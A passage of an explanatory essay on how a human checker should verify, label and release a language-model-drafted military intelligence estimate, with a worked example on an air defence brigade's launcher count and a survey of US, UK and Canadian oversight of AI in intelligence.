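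Later estimates fit that reading fairly well. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in nine months to a year, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. That is a delay of about six months. The same article reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which supports the administration's account of the physical damage. In March 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, still described the enrichment programme as "obliterated" in written testimony quoted by Hall and Schneid (2026).

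The DIA official said in June 2025 that reviewing the sites themselves would give the best indication. Seventeen months later, Iran still hadn't let international inspectors return to the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The Associated Press' *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran angered Trump* (2025) reported that Hegseth dismissed DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, in August 2025. Analysts may well have concluded that he was dismissed because of the Iran assessment, though the timing doesn't prove it, and that belief gives them a motive to avoid unwelcome judgments.

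The case suggests that the drafter of an estimate should put the confidence level, and the reasons for it, directly after each judgment. A label on the cover is easy to lose, and it gives every finding the same confidence level. A satellite image can show that a tunnel entrance has collapsed but not whether the centrifuges behind it survived, so those two findings should have different levels.

### What a checker may sign

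A checker who hasn't seen all the sources still has to sign off on a level of confidence. A workable rule is to approve no more confidence than the examined sources alone would support. A source counts as examined if the checker has read it, or if a named person with access has compared it with the draft and answered questions about its quality. If the checker knows that an unread report contradicts the draft, they still have to take that report into account.

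Applying the rule to the 2002 Iraq estimate would have removed Curveball's unvetted reports. The few remaining reports on mobile weapons factories could not have justified high confidence.

One objection is that the rule penalises the best intelligence, which is often the most closely held. In September 1961, an official without access to the Corona photographs would have had to leave them out and could have signed only for low confidence, even though the new estimate had much better evidence than the previous one. If checkers did this routinely, commanders would see "low confidence" on nearly everything and stop reading it. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

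The rule limits this drawback only when someone with access is willing to answer. If the drafter is a human analyst who has read the closed report, the estimate can also give that analyst's higher confidence, under the analyst's name, next to the checker's. The commander can then decide how much to trust the analyst's word. But if a model drafted the estimate and was the only reader of the closed report, no person holds the confidence the draft expresses, and the checker has no one's judgment to defer to. The rule should therefore be applied more strictly to machine drafts than to human ones.

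### The judgment rewritten

The checker and the drafting office replace the two original sentences with these:

> The 7th Air Defence Brigade likely has 16 to 24 launchers. We have not established how many are operational. We have low confidence in this range because we based it on one five-month-old image of the garrison and a database record last reviewed six years ago.

"Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The analyst puts the chance of fewer than 16 launchers at about 10 percent, because the brigade may have lost some after the image was taken or some in the image may be decoys. They put the chance of more than 24 at about 20 percent, because the brigade may have received new equipment after the old count. That leaves about 70 percent for the range of 16 to 24, which fits "likely". Another analyst could dispute these judgments, but "very likely" would require the chances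 of falling outside the range to total 20 percent or less, and here they total about 30.

The word "has" covers every launcher that belongs to the brigade, wherever it is, so the image alone isn't enough to establish the number. In the range "16 to 24", 16 is the number the image shows and 24 is the number the record lists, which is also full strength for three battalions of eight. No source supports a figure in between, so shortening the range to "about 20" would be inventing a number.

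"Not established" means that nobody has counted the working launchers, which is different from thinking that few of them work, so the term is deliberately off the likelihood scale. "Operational" should mean able to fire, and the office needs to define it in the estimate, because a launcher that can only drive is no threat to an aircraft. The agent's claim that most of the launchers work stays out of this judgment and in the estimate's separate statement on working launchers, along with the age of the reports and a warning that they come from a single source.

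"Our" refers to people who have read the draft and adopted it. "In the range" limits the confidence level to one judgment, so that nobody can apply it to the condition of the launchers. "Low" follows from the rule, and would be the right level even for someone who had read everything, because none of the four sources gives a recent count of the whole brigade. New images of the places where a third battalion might be could raise it to "moderate", particularly if they showed the eight missing launchers.

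## Deciding whether to release, qualify or hold the estimate

The rewritten estimate puts the 7th Brigade's launchers at 16 to 24, with low confidence. The checker can't improve it much without new evidence, and it may still be wrong. Someone now has to decide whether the commander gets it today, later or only in part.

### Five choices

The checker can release the estimate, release it with the unchecked claims marked, remove those claims, send the draft to someone with access to the sources, or hold it. Many drafts need a combination of these, because some claims may be ready when others aren't.

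Releasing a draft without warnings is appropriate when someone has checked every claim that matters to the decision against its source. This is quick, and people are more likely to read a short text without warnings. But readers will assume that someone has checked any claim without a warning, so releasing a half-checked draft this way misleads them even if every figure turns out to be right.

Marking the weak figures in an estimate lets the commander have it on time and know which figures to treat with caution. The main argument for marking, given in PHIA's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, is that customers can allow for an uncertainty in their decisions if they know about it. (PHIA, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, sets standards for British analysts.) But marks get lost when somebody copies a number onto a slide, so each mark should be in the same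 sentence as its number. There should also be few marks, because readers are likely to ignore them if a page has 40.

The checker should remove a claim that has failed a check, as "18 to 20 are operational" did. Removing a claim that nobody could check is riskier. Suppose a closed report had warned that the brigade's new missiles reach twice as far as the old ones. If the checker deleted that warning from the estimate because they couldn't read the report, the commander would plan for the old range without knowing that anyone had suggested otherwise. Where the rules allow, the estimate should at least state that it leaves something out.

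Sending the draft to someone with access to the closed source makes sense when the decision depends on that source and the person can answer in time. Usually few people have access, and they may belong to the office that runs the agent, which has an interest in the agent looking reliable.

Holding an estimate is the safest choice for the checker, but not always for the commander, who will probably use the previous estimate instead. For the 7th Brigade, that might be the 24 launchers in record A, with no warning about the record's age. A hold is easiest to justify when the estimate would lead to an action that nobody can undo, such as boarding a Chinese ship. The commander should know that a hold is in place, why, and when it will end.

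### When another check is worth its cost

The choice between a marked release and further checking depends on the chance of a material error, the loss from acting on it, the share of such errors the check would catch, and the time and effort the check would take. An error is material if correcting it would change what the commander does.

Suppose the commander plans against 24 working launchers, the top of the range. The dangerous error is then a total above 24, which the analyst put at about 20 percent. Let the loss from acting on that error be 100, and suppose that new images of the likely hiding places would reveal the extra launchers 60 percent of the time. The images then save, on average,

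0.20 × 100 × 0.60 = 12.

If they cost 8, counting the delay and the other targets the satellite has to skip, they are worth having. If the aircraft will stay far enough from the garrison to reduce the loss to 50, the saving is

0.20 × 50 × 0.60 = 6,

which is less than the cost, so a marked release is better. The two options break even at a loss of about 67.

These inputs are illustrative, and real ones would be uncertain. The office could estimate the chance of an error by auditing its earlier estimates. If it re-examined 50 and found material errors in 10, its best guess would be 20 percent, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be from 11 to 33 percent. An audit is also more likely to catch a misquoted source than a source that was wrong, because the office may never learn how many launchers the enemy had.

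An office can measure how many errors a check catches by testing it on cases where the office already knows the answer. It could photograph friendly brigades that have hidden some of their launchers, or plant false figures in a draft and see which ones the checker finds. If a check catches 12 of 20 errors, its estimated catch rate is 60 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 80 percent.

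The commander's staff has to estimate the loss, because the checker doesn't know the plan. The loss has no natural unit, so the staff has to decide, for instance, how many days' delay it would accept to avoid losing an aircraft. The time and effort needed for the check are the easiest inputs to estimate.

With the loss fixed at 100, the saving is about 4 at the low ends of the two ranges and about 26 at the high ends. A cost of 8 lies between them, so the calculation can't settle a close case. It is more useful for finding which input matters most and which checks can't help. For example, new images would save nothing if the aircraft will take the northern route whether the brigade has 16 launchers or 32.

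The sum also leaves out the effect of the marks. The expected loss before any check is 0.20 × 100, or 20. If a marked release prompts the commander to take precautions that cut this loss by a quarter, it falls to 15. The images would then save 9, barely more than they cost.

Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. If one error in 100 causes a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the average loss rises from 100 to 199. That increase comes from an event that the office has probably never experienced and can't estimate from its own records. Before an action that could start a war, the staff should therefore consider the worst plausible loss as well as the average.

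### What to attach

The commander needs a short record of what the checker did. For each important claim, it should give the source, who compared the claim with that source, what that person had access to, and the result. The access entry should state whether the person read the report itself, a tearline or only a description, because a general clearance is too vague. The record should also list any source material that nobody saw.

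In Britain, PHIA (2025) already requires assessments to be "auditable", with full references. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects analysts to record their sources clearly enough for an audit. References show where a claim is supposed to come from but not whether anyone looked at the source, so the attached record adds that information.

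The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* argues that the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as weighing the biases of sources, aren't recorded in the finished document. It proposes that AI tools record each step in a log that others can search and audit. This would help a checker a good deal. The log could show which passages the model received, but it would show a comparison with the draft only if a person had made one.

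The office should also keep the request, the drafts and the retrieval log. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, the US National Archives wants agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results if they rely on AI to make decisions or conduct official business. Agencies decide for themselves when personal convenience becomes official business, but an estimate that a commander will use to plan a flight is clearly official business.

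The record can expose a source, for example by stating that two reports come from one agent. The full record may therefore have to stay with people who have access, while the commander gets a shorter copy with job titles instead of names.

### Telling decision-makers about the AI

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an early and detailed proposal on disclosure in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The researchers did the work for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, and ran an election security exercise with 16 senior officials, using invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

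The officials examined AI-based findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and wanted other sources to corroborate its findings before taking any high-stakes action. A few asked how the developers had trained and tested the system. Others felt they didn't know enough, and one said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

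Hughes and colleagues concluded that analysts don't need to label every use of AI. If a tool played only a small part, such as helping to corroborate a source, mentioning it could clutter the report or lead readers to give the tool too much weight. If an error by the AI could make the whole assessment invalid, the case for disclosure is much stronger. Most participants thought that a final product would usually need no more detail than a statement that AI had been used. The study recommended the following:

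- PHIA should set a threshold for disclosure and standard wording for the caveats.
- Technical detail should be available on request, for instance in an annex.
- Decision-makers should have the option of a short expert briefing just before a high-stakes meeting.
- The government should accredit AI systems used for intelligence analysis.

The study also proposed combining a model's accuracy and its past consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating, and using that rating to help word the assessment. This could work for a classifier that answers the same kind of question every time, but it is poorly suited to a drafted estimate, because one paragraph can contain a copied figure, a guess and a misreading, and the same rating would apply to all three. The error rates behind the rating would still be a useful starting point for the chance of error in the calculation above.

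The officials may have been more cautious because they knew researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues excluded tactical and operational decisions, and the flight past the 7th Brigade was one of these. They also expected officials to ask for less reassurance as AI became familiar, so repeating the exercise today might produce different results.

In January 2025 the United States adopted its own threshold in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, which has a labelling rule for products that AI substantially influenced. The British standards of March 2025 apply to every assessment, whether a person or AI drafted it. The company OSINT Combine's guide for open-source analysts, *Citing AI used in OSINT Workflows*, also distinguishes when they should and should not cite AI.

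*AI and expertise*, a September 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, suggests a reason to disclose that a model drafted the estimate, whatever the model's error rate. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers, who can't watch an enemy's missile systems themselves, hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. If that is right, an analyst who lets a model draft the estimate passes on part of the job the commander delegated to the analyst. The commander might be content with that, but can't agree to it without knowing about it.

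The label "AI assisted in this product" doesn't help a commander much, because it could mean that a model corrected the spelling or that it invented the number of launchers. Once most products carry the label, people will also stop noticing it. It would be better to disclose both what the AI did and what a person has checked, for example "A language model drafted this estimate, and a person has compared every figure except the second with its source."

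### More time for sources, or more text to check

Supporters of AI drafting argue that it frees analysts for work that only they can do. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an all-source analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. They also warn that analysts who refuse to use available tools may miss important material and so breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage. In *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), the American technology policy group SCSP criticised managers who had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. It expected future systems to transform the profession.

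On the other hand, Hughes and colleagues accept that manually corroborating AI output could take up all the time the AI saves.

Which side is right depends on how many estimates an analyst is responsible for, as a rough calculation shows. The 45 working days saved come to 360 hours, at eight hours a day. Tracing the 60 figures in an estimate takes 20 hours, so the saved time is enough for 18 machine-drafted estimates a year. An analyst responsible for 10 would have 160 hours left for testing the sources themselves. One responsible for 40 would be 440 hours short, and would either work much longer or sign for figures that nobody had traced.

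Software that displays the cited passage next to each claim might raise that limit by cutting the tracing time from 20 minutes a figure to five. The same 360 hours would then cover 72 estimates. The software wouldn't help with reports the checker isn't allowed to open. Deloitte's figure predates modern language models, so the saving may now be larger.

Whether AI drafting improves the checking depends mostly on how managers use the hours it saves. Checking probably improves if they ask for the same number of estimates, and probably gets worse if they ask for four times as many because drafting is faster. An office can protect itself by accepting only as many machine drafts as its checkers have time to trace, and by reporting how many estimates it has checked rather than how many it has drafted.

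The evidence that AI helps is also stronger for some uses than for others. Most of the benefits that Hughes and colleagues describe come from sorting, summarising and searching large amounts of material. A tool that finds an image the analyst had missed adds to the evidence for an estimate, but one that only turns existing evidence into fluent prose does not, even if it saves a lot of typing.

### Responsibility and outside review

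People are still responsible for an estimate that AI drafts. Hughes and colleagues hold that the organisation producing an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the AI methods behind it, and American rules likewise leave analysis to agency staff. In practice, the analyst who adopts the draft answers for its judgments, the checker for the comparisons listed in the record, and the commander for acting despite the stated gaps. Without a record, it is hard to establish afterwards what each of them knew.

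In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the intelligence, armed services and defence spending committees, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to IANS, the senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate the Minab strike and the Chinese ship episode. They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed and called for more openness about the findings.

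The senators accused the administration of putting speed ahead of governance and criticised its revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era policy on AI. President Trump replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) says the new one moved the priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The letter relied on press reports for both incidents, so it isn't further evidence of what happened.

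The senators' letter says that strong tradecraft should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No office could meet that standard. Human analysts have never managed it for their own errors, and an office that took it literally would hold nearly everything. An office could meet a rule that every unchecked AI-generated claim must be marked, and an inspector could test compliance by reopening the sources.

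As of early December, there is no public sign that either official has replied or that a new inquiry has begun in response. In late October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the same two incidents when they asked the White House for a private briefing by 11 November. Wilkinson reported that they mainly wanted to know about President Trump's own use of chatbots and what records his staff keep of it.

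The Pentagon's inspector general had already examined a related programme, completing a joint evaluation on 10 February 2026 of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated the Maven targeting programme. The report is classified, so the public can learn its title and date but not its findings.

It appears in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, a memo of 29 June 2026 from the Office of Inspector General of the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name). The memo opened a review of unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports, including the one on Maven, so the Pentagon apparently still had work to do on that programme. The review began almost three months before the senators wrote, so it isn't an answer to them.

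The Pentagon's internal oversight looks weak. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reporting on a GAO audit). Officials also acknowledged that AI projects don't always follow the department's guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, so the finding may not apply to tools that draft text.

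NSIRA, the independent body that reviews Canada's intelligence agencies, is taking a broader approach. Its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which was in progress in December 2025, covers national security and intelligence work in general.

Inspectors can often read the compartmented reports that the checker can't. They could take a sample of released estimates, read the reports behind them and count how often the record was right. They arrive months too late to stop a bad estimate, but their counts would give offices the error rates they need to compare the consequences of releasing, qualifying or holding an estimate.

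### The decision on the 7th Brigade

The commander's staff picks a route well clear of the garrison and puts the loss from a material error at 50. New images would therefore reduce the expected loss by 6, but collecting them would cause a loss of 8. The checker chooses a marked release, and the collection staff requests the images at low priority, which reduces the loss from collecting them because the satellite doesn't have to skip anything urgent.

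One obstacle remains. B's owner has approved the word "most" for the commander's use in planning, but the partner service hasn't agreed to any mention of D by the deadline. The checker removes D from the estimate. This loses no evidence, because D only repeats what B's agent said. The passage on working launchers now reads:

> One human source reported 14 months ago that most of the brigade's launchers worked, but nobody has confirmed this. Imagery from five months ago shows 16 launchers but not whether they work. We have no count of working launchers.

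The judgment of 16 to 24 launchers, with low confidence, stays as it was. The full record, which the office keeps, has these entries:

| Claim | Source | Who compared them, and with what access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database lists 24 launchers | A | Checker, who read the record | Matches, but the date of the count is unknown |
| 16 launchers were in the garrison | C | Image analyst, who recounted without knowing the figure | Matches |
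| Most launchers work | B | Colleague admitted to the compartment, who read the report | Matches, but rests on one agent |
| The brigade likely has 16 to 24 launchers | A and C | Checker, who read both | A judgment that no source states |

Below the table, the record continues:

> The checker has not seen the agent reporting behind D, any image of places where a third battalion might be, or comments on the brigade held outside the main database. No air defence specialist has reviewed the estimate. A language model wrote the first draft, and the checker and the drafting office rewrote all of it. The office has kept the request, the drafts and the retrieval log. The decision is to release the estimate with marks, for planning the distant route only, and to review it in 30 days, or at once if new images arrive or fighting begins.

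The commander's copy leaves out D and gives no details of B beyond the approved wording. Limiting the estimate to the distant route matters because the decision depended on a loss of 50. If the staff later moves the flight closer to the garrison, the loss rises back towards 100, and the checker should hold the estimate until the images arrive.
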